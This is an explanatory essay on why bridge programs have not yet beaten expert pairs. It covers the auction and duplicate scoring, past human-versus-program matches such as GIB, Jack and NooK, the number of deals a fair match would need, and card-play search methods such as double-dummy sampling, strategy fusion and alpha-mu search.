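# Which limitations of current AI systems will last: bridge, other games, and how to tell a lasting gap from a temporary one

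## What would it mean for a gap between machines and people to last?

Contract bridge is a card game for four people who play as two partnerships. It is among the most popular games in the world, its basic rules fit on a few pages, and programmers have worked on it for decades. Yet nobody has shown a program that beats expert pairs at the whole game. Bridge is therefore a convenient case for asking what it would mean for a gap between machines and people to last.

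The contrast with Go is odd. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A successor that started with only the rules then beat an older version 100–0 after three days of training, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective. People still win occasionally. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo in July 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The significance of such a win depends on the terms, because a head start of a few stones makes a large difference in Go. Before AlphaGo, programs beat leading professionals only when the programs began with four extra stones on the board.

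Hidden information does not explain much of the difference between bridge, where players cannot see each other's cards, and Go, where the whole board is visible, because programs have mastered other games with hidden information. Libratus reached superhuman strength at two-player no-limit poker, as Pinheiro recounts in *Poker AI* (2026). In Stratego, a board game in which each side conceals the ranks of its 40 pieces, the program Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 wins to one with four draws, according to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026). Size does not explain much either, since Stratego has more than 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements and bridge has only about 5 × 10²⁸ possible deals.

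*Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025), a paper on solving bridge hands by computer, describes bridge as having had "little AI progress for over 25 years". Headlines in 2022 announced that a machine had beaten bridge champions. Noam Brown, then an AI researcher at Meta, replied that the program had neither bid nor played with human partners, and that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge" (Fortune, 2022).

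Go, chess, bridge, poker and Stratego are all closed games, meaning that their rules, legal moves and scoring are fixed and fully stated. A computer can therefore play millions of practice games and score each one without help. Go and chess are games of perfect information, in which each player sees everything that matters. Bridge, poker and Stratego are games of imperfect information. Search means working through possible sequences of moves and replies and picking the move that leads to the best one. In self-play, a program learns by playing with or against copies of itself, and comes to make the moves that led to wins more often. Ataraxos played 163 million such games, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Scaling means giving the same method more data, more computing power or a larger model.

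AlphaGo combined these techniques. One neural network, a model that learns from examples instead of following handwritten rules, proposed promising moves. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. The search followed only the promising sequences of moves, so AlphaGo examined roughly a thousandth as many positions as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

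### The rules of bridge

North and South play as partners against East and West. Each player receives 13 of the 52 cards and sees only those. The cards are then played in 13 tricks. Each hand contributes one card to a trick, and the best card wins it. Before the first trick, the players bid based on how many tricks each side thinks it can win.

That first phase is the auction. In turn, each player passes or makes a bid, which consists of a number from one to seven and either a suit or "notrump". The number counts tricks above six. A bid of four spades is therefore an undertaking to win ten tricks with spades as trumps, the suit that beats all others. Each new bid must outrank the one before it, and three passes in a row after a bid end the auction. The last bid becomes the contract. (A player may also "double" an opponent's bid, which raises the stakes.)

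Bids are also the only lawful way for partners to tell each other about their hands before the play, so partnerships give them agreed meanings, or conventions. For many pairs, an opening bid of two clubs means a very strong hand, regardless of how many clubs it contains. Partners may make their agreements as elaborate as they like within the organisers' regulations, but their opponents have a right to know what each bid means.

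In the partnership that won the auction, the player who first named the suit of the contract becomes the declarer. The opponent to the declarer's left plays the first card. The declarer's partner then lays all 13 cards face up on the table as the dummy and takes no further part, and the declarer plays both hands. The two opponents, the defenders, try to win enough tricks to defeat the contract. Everyone must follow the suit of the first card if possible. A player who has none of that suit may play a trump, and the highest trump wins the trick. From the first lead onwards, each of the three active players can see a different set of 26 cards.

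Bridge scoring rewards pairs that judge their cards accurately. PZBS's *LAW 77*, the Polish bridge federation's copy of the scoring table, gives 30 points for each trick above six in hearts or spades and 20 in clubs or diamonds. In notrump, the first such trick is worth 40 and the rest 30. A contract whose bid tricks are worth 100 points or more is a "game" and earns a large bonus. Contracts for 12 or 13 tricks, called slams, earn even larger bonuses. Only tricks that the pair has bid for count towards these bonuses, and if the declarer takes fewer tricks than the contract requires, the defenders score instead. So a pair wants to bid high enough to earn a bonus but no higher than it can make, and each partner has to judge this without seeing the other's cards.

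### One deal at two tables

With a single table, the pair dealt the aces usually wins. Tournament players avoid this problem by using duplicate scoring, in which different people play the same cards. In a match between two teams of four, Team A's first pair sits North–South at table 1 and its second pair sits East–West at table 2. Team B fills the other seats. Suppose that the North–South cards can win ten tricks with spades as trumps, and that the lower of the two sets of bonuses and penalties applies ("not vulnerable", in bridge terms).

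| | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North–South pair | Team A | Team B |
| Contract | Four spades | Two spades |
| Tricks won | 10 | 10 |
| Points for tricks | 4 × 30 = 120 | 4 × 30 = 120 |
| Bonus | 300 (game) | 50 (less than game) |
| North–South score | 420 | 170 |

Team A gains 420 points at the first table and concedes 170 at the second, so it is 250 ahead on the deal. A fixed scale converts the difference into international match points (IMPs), and in PZBS's *METHODS OF SCORING AND CONDITIONS OF CONTEST* a difference of 220 to 260 points is worth 6 IMPs. If Team B had also bid four spades and taken ten tricks, neither team would have gained any IMPs, however good the North–South cards were. Since both declarers won the same number of tricks, all 6 IMPs came from the auction.

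The IMP scale is roughly logarithmic. A difference of 20 points is worth 1 IMP, and a difference of 4,000 or more is worth only 24, so one disastrous deal does not decide a long match. Most major team championships use this scale, according to The Bridge World's *Tournament Scoring and Reports*.

Some luck remains even when both pairs hold the same cards. Suppose one pair bids six spades while the other stops in four, and the twelfth trick depends on which defender holds a particular king. If the king is well placed, the pair in six scores 980 and the pair in four scores 480. If it is badly placed, the pair in six loses 50 and the pair in four scores 450. The difference is 500 points, or 11 IMPs, either way, so the position of one card determines whether a reasonable decision to bid six wins or loses them. A match between a program and an expert pair therefore needs many deals before the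 result means much.

### Four kinds of gap

The claim that people will stay ahead at bridge could mean four quite different things. We can illustrate this with the example of someone who wants to know how a village will vote on a new road.

A gap may exist through neglect, because few people have spent serious effort or computing on the task. Good evidence of neglect would be a small number of recorded attempts, followed by rapid progress with existing methods once a capable group tries. Slow progress alone is poor evidence. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* finds virtually no advance in bridge bidding since 1996, but that could be because few people tried or because many tried and failed.

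A gap of scale shrinks as the same method gets more data, computing or model size, much as a poll's margin of error falls from about ten percentage points with 100 people to about three with 1,000. To establish such a gap, researchers hold the method fixed, vary the resources and plot the results, which may not improve steadily. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes bridge programs whose algorithms were developed with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions and reason. At a search budget of 100, a program with search had an average win rate of 60.1% against the version without it. The rate rose to 72.5% at a budget of 800, then fell to 66.5% at 1,600. These are averages of five runs with a spread of roughly five points either way, so the final drop may be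 noise, or additional search may have stopped helping.

A limit of method is a different problem, a shortfall that remains when a given method is scaled up but that another method could remove. For example, a pollster who calls only landlines can make more calls and get a more precise estimate of what landline owners think, but will never reach villagers who have only a mobile phone. Knocking on doors would reach them. Showing that a limit is of this kind takes evidence that the method stops improving as it is scaled up and that another method does better. Stratego comes close to providing both. Spider's Web notes that earlier programs had not reached Ataraxos's level even with far larger computing budgets. Much of the difference came from an extra neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are, so that the program can search through plausible layouts.

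The bridge experiments show the same trouble on a small scale. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* reports that in one of the five runs, the bidding rule rewarded suit bids without an upper limit, so the program kept bidding until it reached slams it could not make. Search helped the program beat its own searchless version in about four-fifths of their contests, but it did not make up for the faulty bidding rule. Against WBridge5, a former computer world champion that researchers use as their standard opponent, the program still lost by more than 5,000 points a deal.

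A limit in principle is a shortfall that no method can remove under stated assumptions. For example, if a village council publishes only the totals of a vote, 412 for a road and 388 against, no person or computer can work out from them how a particular villager voted. This limit assumes that only the totals are available, so it no longer holds if the villager tells a friend. Evidence for a limit in principle consists of a proof and a check that its assumptions hold for the real task.

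Bridge has some limits in principle. When a declarer must guess which defender holds a missing queen, and nothing in the bidding or the play favours either, no strategy will be right more than half the time. This limit applies equally to people and machines. A limit in principle leaves machines behind people only if its assumptions apply to machines but not to people, and arguments that computers can never do some task often don't address this condition.

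The kind of gap also does not determine how long it will last. A gap caused by neglect can last half a century if nobody takes an interest in it, while one caused by a limit of method can look permanent until a single new idea closes it. Sorting gaps by kind shows what would have to change to close them, which is more useful than a predicted date, though telling the kinds apart in practice requires separate tests.

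### Which machine, against which people?

Claims about what "AI" cannot do often mix up comparisons between people and three kinds of system. A bare model is a language model that works only from its own output, without other software. A model with tools can also run code or use other programs. A purpose-built program, such as AlphaGo or Ataraxos, is made to play one game or a family of games and may be useless for anything else.

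Results for a language model alone, a language model with tools, and a purpose-built program do not carry over from one to another. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* describes a bot, running on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, that repeatedly beat a solo card game at its hardest difficulty. The bot used the programming language Python for its numerical work, and Astra alone might do much worse. Similarly, a chatbot that bids badly at bridge does not show how well the best possible bridge program would play. The claim that machines have yet to master bridge is about purpose-built programs, which have so far been the strongest of the three at most games. If such a program ever beats the experts, a language model allowed to run it will play about as well.

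The conditions must also be fair to the human players. Sony's table tennis robot Ace has nine cameras around the court, and its makers kept its speed and reach comparable to a trained athlete's. "It's very easy to build a superhuman table tennis robot," Sony AI's president Michael Spranger says in the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026). He explains that a machine could suck in the ball and fire it back too fast for anyone to return. The bridge equivalent would be a program that bid using a code it could not explain to its opponents. It might win, but it would break the rules on disclosure.

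A claim that a machine is "better than people" also needs to specify which people. Sony AI's robot Ace beat three of five elite players in April 2025 but lost to professionals, and by December it was beating professionals too, according to The Decoder's *Sony AI builds the first robot to reach expert level*. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) separates these levels in its tests of Obscuro, a program for a kind of chess in which the players cannot see the whole board. Obscuro first scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program, then won 97 games and lost 3 against people of varying strength. The paper calls it superhuman only after a further 20 games against the top human player, who had a night to study the first ten.

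A superhuman player can still lose quite often. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), built for an online strategy game, won 189 games and lost 67, about a quarter, against the person the game's community regards as its best player ever. Perfect play is a far higher standard. In poker, Pinheiro distinguishes Cepheus, which "essentially solved" the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, from Libratus, which outplayed people at the version without them but did not solve it.

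Perfect play in bridge has been worked out only for small parts of the game. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* solves every ending in which each player has seven cards left, assuming that all four hands are visible. A program can beat an expert pair without perfect play, because experts make mistakes too. It has to bid, play the contract and defend a little better than they do, over enough deals for the difference to show.

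## How far behind the best people are bridge programs?

Nobody has measured the gap well. Most contests between bridge programs and people covered only part of the game, and the few that covered all of it were small or informal. Still, the results suggest the best programs play a contract about as well as experts but bid less reliably.

### How many deals would a fair match need?

A fair match would set four copies of a program against two expert pairs, with duplicate scoring, and require the program to bid as well as play. Each side would disclose its conventions beforehand. The program would have to account for its opponents' conventions, because a player who misreads a bid also misjudges the bidder's hand. The copies could communicate only through legal bids and card plays.

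The match would also have to be long enough for skill to outweigh luck. Let s be the spread (the standard deviation) of the result on a single deal, and let d be the program's true advantage in IMPs a deal. Over n deals, the luck in the average result shrinks to s/√n. Statisticians usually accept a lead as real if it exceeds 1.96 times that figure, since two equal teams would end up that far apart only one time in 20. Setting d equal to 1.96 × s/√n and solving for n gives:

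n = (1.96 × s / d)²

Ginsberg (2011), in *GIB*, a paper about the bridge program of that name that he wrote in the 1990s, supplies rough values for both quantities. He puts the spread at about 5.5 IMPs a deal, a figure he had from Jeff Goldsmith in a personal communication. He also estimates that experts are about 1.5 IMPs a deal better than average club players, and that the strongest players in the world are about 0.5 better still. An advantage of 0.5 is therefore a sensible target for a program that claims to be better than experts:

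n = (1.96 × 5.5 / 0.5)² = 21.56² ≈ 465 deals

A test of 465 deals is a minimum, because a program whose true advantage was exactly 0.5 IMPs would have only an even chance of passing. Bad luck would push its average below the passing mark half the time. It would need about 950 deals for an 80% chance. A gap of 1.5 IMPs takes only about 52 deals to detect. A short match can therefore reveal a weak program, but it can't show that a strong one is slightly better than the experts.

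### Tests of one skill at a time

In his 1992 book *Bridge, My Way*, Zia Mahmood, one of the world's top players, offered to bet £1 million that no computer would beat a team of four of his choosing. The offer looked safe at the time. Bob Hamman, who had won the Bermuda Bowl, a world team championship, seven times, said in 1994 that bridge programs "would have to improve to be hopeless." Mahmood withdrew the bet a few years later, around the time that the program GIB was starting to find expert plays. No program had won the bet, and in 1999 he beat GIB and several other programs in a match. He had apparently become less sure that his team would keep winning, but his doubt is weaker evidence of the programs' strength than a match result.

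GIB's best-known result came in a par contest at the 1998 world championships in France. In a par contest, everyone plays the same specially composed deals as declarer. GIB joined a field of 34 of the best card players in the world, each of whom faced 12 problems over two days. It led halfway through and finished twelfth.

That was impressive for a program, but the contest involved no bidding, defence or cooperation with a partner, and it had only twelve problems. Ginsberg notes that the winner, Michael Rosenberg, made one more mistake than the runner-up and won only because he played faster. The time penalties slightly favoured GIB, which took about ten minutes a deal, while people were allowed 90.

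Larger tests of GIB's card play gave similar results. On 180 practice deals from the teaching program Bridge Master, GIB succeeded on 100, while Bridge Baron, an established commercial program, succeeded on 33. With more time, larger samples and better information about the opponents' bids, GIB's success rate rose from 56% to 64%. Ginsberg also used records of world and national championships to count how often declarers made a mistake that would lose the contract if all the cards were visible. GIB, playing against itself, made such mistakes about as often as the human declarers. This measure slightly favors the program, because good declarers also set problems for defenders who cannot see their cards, and the count leaves out that skill.

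GIB also did well in two bidding tests, but they were too short to show whether it bid as well as experts. In 1998 and 2000, programs bid 20 deals that experts had already bid and played, with a score of zero for matching the average expert result. GIB scored +2 IMPs the first time and +9 the second. The spread over 20 deals is about 25 IMPs, so GIB could have been considerably worse than the experts, or better. Ginsberg himself did not think GIB bid at expert level. He says it was fortunate that most of the problems fell within its database of about 3,000 bidding rules, and that outside them its bidding "deteriorates drastically".

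Programs also had uneven results in the longest-running comparison from this period. In *Bots Eye Views*, Pavlicek gave programs the problems from his monthly contests for human players from February 2001 to August 2006, 33 contests on bidding and 33 on card play. Each contest had six problems worth up to ten points each, and no program scored more than 56 out of 60. No program reached the average human score in the third through sixth bidding contests, but four programs beat it in the ninth and the thirteenth.

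Results on six problems are weak evidence of which program is best. Bridge Baron won the first two bidding contests, then finished ahead of only a joke entry in the third. The programs' occasional wild bids are more revealing. In one contest GIB jumped straight to the seven level, which commits a pair to winning all 13 tricks. Pavlicek also saw that the programs tended to undervalue hands with very uneven suits. He concluded that "People are safe for now," even though his scoring was fairly lenient. He usually gave a bid outside his listed options the same mark as the worst option instead of zero.

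He also had to adapt some problems because the programs didn't understand the bidding conventions involved. For example, none of them understood an opening bid that showed at least five hearts and four clubs, so he let them treat it as a more ordinary weak bid, an allowance that opponents in a real match would not have made.

### Matches over the whole game

The closest thing to a fair match was a series described in the Dutch magazine *IMP* in 2005 and 2006. Jack, a Dutch program that had by then won the computer championship several times, played the whole game against seven top Dutch pairs. The players included a Bermuda Bowl winner and two reigning European champions. Jack beat three of the seven pairs, including the European champions, but lost overall by 359 IMPs to 385 over 196 deals.

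The experts led by only 0.13 IMPs a deal, and luck alone could account for 0.77 either way, so Jack may have been anywhere from about 0.9 IMPs a deal worse than these pairs to about 0.6 better. It is therefore unlikely that Jack was as far behind them as an average club player is behind an expert. The series was too short to show which side was stronger. If the true difference was 0.13 IMPs a deal, it would take about 6,600 deals to establish. Jack's results against individual pairs mean very little, because it played only about 28 deals against each.

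Jack did much worse in a second comparison. In 2009 Phillip Martin, an expert player, began a four-year series of contests against the program. He held one hand while Jack played the other three. At a second table, Jack played all four hands of the same deal, so the design isolates the value of a human expert in one seat. Martin won every contest by a large margin.

This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch series. Martin was one player reporting on his own contests, and he had years to learn Jack's habits, while the Dutch pairs met the program only briefly. But any expert pair could gain the same advantage by playing the same program often enough. A program that matches experts only until they learn its habits is still behind them in an important respect, so a fair match would have to be long enough for the experts to adapt.

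### Programs against programs

The World Computer-Bridge Championship began in 1997 and took place alongside a major human tournament each year. Its main purpose was to find the strongest program, but in 2015 the organisers reused deals that people had already played. Thirty-two came from a semi-final of the Grand National Teams, an American championship, and another 32 from the final of a women's team championship. Eight programs entered, each as a team of four identical copies.

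*19th World Computer-Bridge Championship*, a report on the 2015 event, judges that the top programs often play as well as top people but are clearly worse in certain situations. Some of its examples favour the programs. On one deal, three human experts declared three notrump and received the same low diamond lead. All three won with the ace, although the jack would have been enough, because this kept open a route to dummy's long clubs. Jack and WBridge5, two of the four programs that received that lead, found the same play. On another deal, all four semi-final programs bid and made a slam, while both human teams stopped in game. Bidding the slam was a close decision, and a helpful opening lead made it easier to make.

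Micro Bridge, a Japanese program, wrongly ruled out the actual location of a king because it followed a fixed rule that an opponent who had made a particular kind of bid could hold at most 11 high-card points. (Players count four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack.) The rule helps on about 98% of the deals where it applies, but the program did not set it aside when the rule failed. In the final, WBridge5 lost 14 IMPs on a single deal by misplaying what the report calls a simple combination of cards in one suit.

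These comparisons are limited because the programs and the people never played at the same table. A slam that succeeds against a computer's defence might fail against an expert's.

The championship matches were also too short to rank programs reliably. In 2018, WBridge5 beat the German program Q-Plus Bridge by 158.7 to 155 in a 64-deal semi-final, and its margin equalled the points carried over from the previous round, according to the World Bridge Federation (2018). But in the 2019 final, Micro Bridge beat the Chinese program Synrey Bridge by 120 to 35, according to the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL). The table below applies the earlier arithmetic to several of these contests, again assuming a spread of 5.5 IMPs a deal.

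| Contest | Deals | Average lead, IMPs a deal | Lead needed to rule out luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIB over the average expert, bidding only, 2000 | 20 | 0.45 | 2.41 |
| Dutch expert pairs over Jack, 2005–06 | 196 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Jack over Micro Bridge, 2015 semi-final | 64 | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| Micro Bridge over Synrey Bridge, 2019 final | 64 | 1.33 | 1.35 |

Even the 85-IMP victory in 2019 falls just short of the usual standard. Jack's ten titles are much better evidence of its strength than any single victory.

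The 2019 championship in San Francisco was the last official one. The event's website, World Computer-Bridge Championship, states that "official championships have ended". Some lists show WBridge5 as the winner in 2022 and Q-Plus Bridge in 2023, but those results come from the Unofficial Computer Bridge Championships, which a private organiser ran for bridge program authors. The organiser later stopped holding them as a public event because the rules were too hard to implement without every author's full support. There seems to have been no public championship since 2023.

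### NooK against eight champions

The 2022 headlines came from a different sort of contest. The French company NukkAI had developed NooK, a program that combined neural networks with explicit rules, and that March it invited eight world champions to Paris for a two-day challenge.

The organisers left out the auction and set every contract at three notrump, which requires nine tricks. A champion played each deal as declarer against two computer defenders, and NooK then played the same cards against the same defenders. The champions and NooK never played against each other, and neither side bid or defended.

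There were 800 deals, divided into 80 sets of ten. *Bridge to Explainable AI* reports that NooK came out ahead in 67 of the sets, and according to The Telegraph's *How AI Learned to Win at Bridge*, it won by 6,147 points to 5,238 overall. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because if NooK and the champions had been equally good at this task, NooK would have led in about 40 sets, and leading in more than 49 would have been surprising.

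Nevena Senior, who had won many English titles, said before the event that she had never seen a robot better than her. Thomas Bessis, a French champion, said afterwards that the players sometimes could not understand why the program was doing better than they were. Anna Gulevich came closest to beating it and lost her lead only at the end.

Stephen Muggleton, a professor at Imperial College London whose research group had developed the approach behind NooK, called the result "a fundamental breakthrough in the application of white box AI". A white box system is one whose decisions people can follow, unlike a neural network that gives an answer without a usable explanation. Muggleton was describing how the program works more than how much of bridge it has mastered. In *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, Brogan names bidding as the researchers' next step. NukkAI's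 co-founder Jean-Baptiste Fantun called the result a "small step for bridge", though a big one for artificial intelligence.

Noam Brown objected that bidding is "the hardest part" and that playing with people who adapt is much harder than playing with a fixed robot (Vanian, 2022, *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*). The design of the challenge supports his first point, since it included no bidding.

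The second part needs explaining, because the champions faced the same robots as NooK. A predictable defender gives information away. Suppose a defender holds only the queen and jack of a suit and has to play one of them. It makes no difference which, so a careful player varies the choice. If a robot always plays the queen, a declarer who sees it play the jack knows that it does not hold the queen. A program that has practised against the robot many times can learn hundreds of such habits. A champion who plays 100 deals has little chance to learn them, and may not think to try, because human defenders are seldom so consistent. At least one experienced player who followed the event suspected that much of NooK's lead came from exploiting these habits.

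NooK's victory therefore covers a small part of bridge. Each player is declarer on about a quarter of deals, dummy on another quarter and a defender on the rest. Most declarers also play in a variety of contracts, usually with information from the auction about where the missing cards are. NukkAI showed that a program can outscore champions as declarer in three notrump against computer defenders. This is stronger than GIB's twelfth place and comes from far more deals, but both results concern the same skill. Tom Townsend, The Telegraph's bridge correspondent, would have bet on the humans beforehand. He said that with bidding included, programs were "nowhere near" the dominance they have in chess.

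### The position in October 2026

No later match seems to have changed this. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), a French article on Ataraxos's victory at Stratego, still counts bridge among the games at which machines have not completely overtaken people. It describes the 2022 challenge as a machine's win at a simplified version of bridge.

In April 2026, a user of the forum run by Bridge Base Online, a large bridge website, asked whether AI had solved the game, because Argine, the robot on the Funbridge app, ranked third in the world on one of the app's leaderboards. (It ranked 1,042nd on the leaderboard for IMPs.) The first reply in the thread, *Has AI solved Bridge AI* (2026), was "not yet". The user suspected that strong players take games on their phones less seriously, and someone objected that the ranking depends on who uses the app. The same person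 recalled that GIB averages in the high 50s, in percentage terms, against English club and tournament players, where 50 is average. If that is right, GIB is better than a typical club player, but the figure comes from one person's memory and doesn't measure GIB against experts.

One explanation given in the same discussion for the slow progress is that there is too little financial interest. This is only an opinion, and the price of computing gives it limited support. Clubic reports an estimate that a full training run for Ataraxos would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 rental prices. Paying programmers and bridge experts would probably cost much more.

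A proper match would not be especially hard to arrange. The champions in Paris played 800 deals in two days, so 465 is manageable, although the auction would add time and every deal would have to be played at two tables. It may be harder to find a program worth entering.

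## Why is playing cards well with hidden hands hard for a computer?

If all four hands lay face up, a computer could play a bridge deal perfectly after about a second of calculation. In the real game, a player has to choose a card without knowing which of many possible layouts of the hidden hands is correct. Most strong programs guess the hidden hands many times and solve each guess as if the cards were visible. This works well enough to rival expert declarers, but it produces some errors that more computing can't remove.

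### Sampling the hidden hands

Until the late 1990s, bridge programs mostly imitated people. They tried to recognise which textbook technique a deal called for and then applied it. GIB used a method that David Levy had proposed in 1989, and Ginsberg reports that all its serious rivals later switched to something similar. The method depends on double-dummy analysis, which means working out the best play of a deal as if all four hands were visible. To choose a card, the program goes through three steps:

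1. It deals the unseen cards at random many times, keeping only deals that fit the bids and the cards played so far. GIB usually kept 50.
2. For every card it could legally play, it works out the double-dummy result in each sampled deal.
3. It plays the card with the best average result.

If s(m, d) is the double-dummy score for playing card m in deal d, the program picks the card m with the largest total of s(m, d) over all the sampled deals.

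Double-dummy analysis of sampled deals works because a card that does well with the hands visible usually does well with them hidden. In *Recursive Monte Carlo Search for Bridge Card Play*, Bouzy, Rimbaud and Ventos finished each sampled deal with random play instead of double-dummy analysis. The program did about 2.7 tricks a deal worse, even with thousands of samples.

### How partition search made it fast

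A program that samples 50 deals and has up to 13 cards to choose from may have to solve 650 positions before it plays a card. Solving each one takes a large search, because there are 52 turns and a player has about four choices at a typical turn.

Programs already had two ways to shorten such a search. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a line of play once it can no longer affect the decision. A transposition table stores the result of each position, so the program doesn't have to solve it again when the same cards are played in a different order. Even with both, Ginsberg's solver generally could not finish searching a full deal.

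Ginsberg's partition search stores whole sets of positions in the table. He explains the idea with noughts and crosses. Once X has filled the top row, the other six squares don't matter, so one entry can stand for about 3⁶ = 729 arrangements. Low cards play the same role in bridge. Suppose only eight spades remain, two in each hand, and North holds the nine and the eight. North will win both tricks wherever the six lower spades lie, so one entry covers all 90 ways to divide them among the other three players. The program replaces a card with an "x" only after the search has proved that the card's rank didn't affect the result.

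In tests on 1,000 deals of 12 to 48 cards, partition search examined roughly 1.57 × N^0.76 positions, where N is the number that older methods examined. A search of a million positions therefore shrank to about 57,000. For full deals of 52 cards, it examined an average of 18,000 positions, which took about a second on a computer of the time. Computers have become much faster since then, and in 2021 a program could sample 20 deals, solve them and choose a card in about a fiftieth of a second.

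### Strategy fusion

The method goes wrong in its third step, where it averages results that no real player could achieve. Suppose a declarer has two ways to make a contract. Line A requires a blind guess about which defender holds the queen of spades, so it works half the time. Line B requires no guess and fails only when East holds both the king of hearts and the king of diamonds, which happens about a quarter of the time. The declarer should choose Line B because it works about 75% of the time.

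Suppose a program samples 200 deals. West holds the queen of spades in 100 of them, and East holds it in the other 100.

| Contracts made | Queen with West (100 deals) | Queen with East (100 deals) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A, as the program scores it | 100 | 100 | 200 (100%) |
| Line A, always playing West for the queen | 100 | 0 | 100 (50%) |
| Line A, always playing East for the queen | 0 | 100 | 100 (50%) |
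| Line B | 75 | 75 | 150 (75%) |

Double-dummy analysis treats the queen as visible, so line A, which depends on guessing where the queen is, succeeds in 100% of the sampled deals. The program therefore chooses it over line B. At the table the queen is hidden, and line A makes the contract only half the time, while line B would make it three-quarters of the time.

This error is called strategy fusion. Frank and Basin (1996) analysed it in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, a study of bridge card play. The calculation combines two strategies, playing as if West holds the queen and playing as if East does, into one that a declarer cannot carry out, because he must do the same thing in all the deals that look the same from his seat.

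Strategy fusion also makes programs put off decisions. Ginsberg gives the example of a declarer who can either postpone guessing where a queen is or follow a cleverer line that works wherever it is. The program's calculation assumes that a postponed guess will turn out right, so the program scores both options at 100% and picks between them at random.

For the same reason, the method assigns no value to gathering information. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a hand in which dummy holds the king, jack, ten and seven of spades and declarer holds the ace, nine, eight and six. Double-dummy analysis always finds four spade tricks, but declarer has only about an even chance of making them because he must guess who has the queen. A good player would play the other suits first, because the defenders' cards in those suits give clues about their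 spades. The program calculates no benefit from doing this, because the queen's location is known in every deal it samples.

### Non-locality

The other error Frank and Basin described, non-locality, means that the right play at one point can depend on what the opponents would have done at another point, even one that the actual play never reaches. In an example that uses the values of a small game tree in Cazenave and Ventos's paper, the hidden cards have three equally likely layouts. Declarer leads a card, and a defender who knows the layout can follow with a high card or a low one. After a high card, declarer must choose between two plans, P and Q.

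| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender plays high, declarer follows plan P | Win | Lose | Lose |
| Defender plays high, declarer follows plan Q | Lose | Win | Win |
| Defender plays low | Win | Lose | Lose |

The defender will play high only in layout 1, because in layouts 2 and 3 he can beat the contract by playing low. Plan Q loses in layout 1, so it never wins, while plan P wins one time in three. But a search that picks the best plan at each position separately chooses Q, because Q wins in two of the three layouts if the defender has played high in all of them. The search then calculates that declarer's original lead never succeeds, and may reject it even if it was the best lead.

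Human players make this kind of inference all the time. In another of Cazenave and Ventos's examples, West is defending against six notrump, a contract to win 12 tricks. He wins the first trick with the ace of diamonds and then leads a small club. If West held the queen of clubs, that lead might let declarer make the contract, so declarer can infer that West doesn't have it. GIB missed the inference and played as if West held the queen.

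According to Bouzy and colleagues, ordinary sampling avoids some of the difficulty because it looks only one card ahead. A program that looks further ahead to fix strategy fusion is fully exposed to non-locality.

### What more computing can and cannot fix

More computing reduces some of the method's mistakes because it allows larger samples. If a dangerous layout occurs in 5% of deals, a sample of 20 deals will miss it 36% of the time, and a sample of 100 less than 1% of the time.

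But a larger sample doesn't fix strategy fusion. Line A in the earlier example would still score 100% with two million sampled deals. Bouzy and colleagues measured the benefit of larger samples by playing copies of the same program against each other with different sample sizes. The copy with three samples beat the copy with one by 1.3 tricks a deal, the copy with ten beat the copy with three by 0.8, and the copy with 30 beat the copy with ten by 0.25. Beyond about 100 samples, the differences were too small to distinguish from luck.

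That levelling-off suggests a limit of method, and several researchers have tried to find another method that does better.

### Repairs and what they cost

Ginsberg based his fix on how experts explain their decisions. An expert may say that he was "playing for West to hold the spade queen", which describes a set of layouts in which a single plan works. GIB can compare such sets instead of averages. An exact version of this calculation took about a minute to solve endings with 32 cards left, and each additional card made it about 100 times slower.

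For full deals, GIB therefore uses an approximation. It goes through the sampled deals one at a time and adds each to a list if a single plan could win in that deal and in all those already listed. It then moves the rejected deals nearer the front and repeats the process, in case a different order produces a better set. In the example with the spade queen, no plan for line A can win in more than 100 of the 200 deals, while line B wins in 150, so GIB now correctly chooses line B.

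The repair helped greatly on composed problems. With it, GIB solved 163 of the 180 Bridge Master deals, up from 100 with sampling alone, and its score on the 12 problems from the 1998 par contest rose from five to 11. On ordinary deals, Ginsberg found an improvement of only about 0.1 IMPs a deal, and he warns that the data were noisy. With the usual spread of 5.5 IMPs, establishing a difference that small would take about 11,600 deals.

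Cazenave and Ventos's alpha-mu search (written αμ) addresses both errors. It commits declarer to the same card in all the sampled deals that look alike, and does this for several of declarer's turns before it uses double-dummy analysis. For each plan, it records a row of ones and zeros showing which sampled deals the plan wins. It discards a row only if another row wins in all the same deals and at least one more. In the three-layout example, it would keep both plan P (1, 0, 0) and plan Q (0, 1, 1) until it had considered the defender's low card. That card gives (1, 0, 0). The defender can choose the worse result for declarer in each layout, so plan Q becomes (0, 0, 0) while plan P stays at (1, 0, 0), and the program can correctly choose plan P.

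In the 2019 version, looking three of declarer's turns ahead took 1.2 seconds a card, compared with 0.1 seconds for ordinary sampling. Without shortcuts, it took almost 19 seconds. On 500 deals in three notrump, chosen so that the result was in doubt, looking ahead raised the success rate only slightly, from 60.2% to 62.0% with samples of 20.

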